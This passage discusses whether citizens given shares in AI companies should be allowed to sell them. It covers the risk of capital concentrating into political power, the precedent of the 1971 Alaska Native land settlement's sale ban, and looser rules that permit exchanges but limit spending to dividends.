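Supporters of cash payments can answer that adults should be free to sell what they own, and that anyone who wants shares could buy them with a basic income. But a sale can also affect people other than the buyer and seller. Trammell and Ho point out that if a few people came to own most of the capital, they might gain political power over everyone else. This is a reason to limit sales even when the sellers know what they are doing.

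Governments have restricted the sale of shares before. In 1971 Congress settled the land claims of Alaska Natives partly by giving them shares in new corporations. They could not sell the shares for twenty years, and Congress later extended the ban unless a corporation's shareholders voted to lift it. Alaska Natives still own most of the shares, but people born after the settlement did not automatically receive any. A national scheme would need to set aside shares for each new generation.

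A ban on sales would also stop people from using their capital in an emergency. A looser rule could let them exchange AI shares for other investments but spend only the dividends. Banks or officials would still have to enforce that rule through the accounts holding the shares, and might be able to freeze those accounts.
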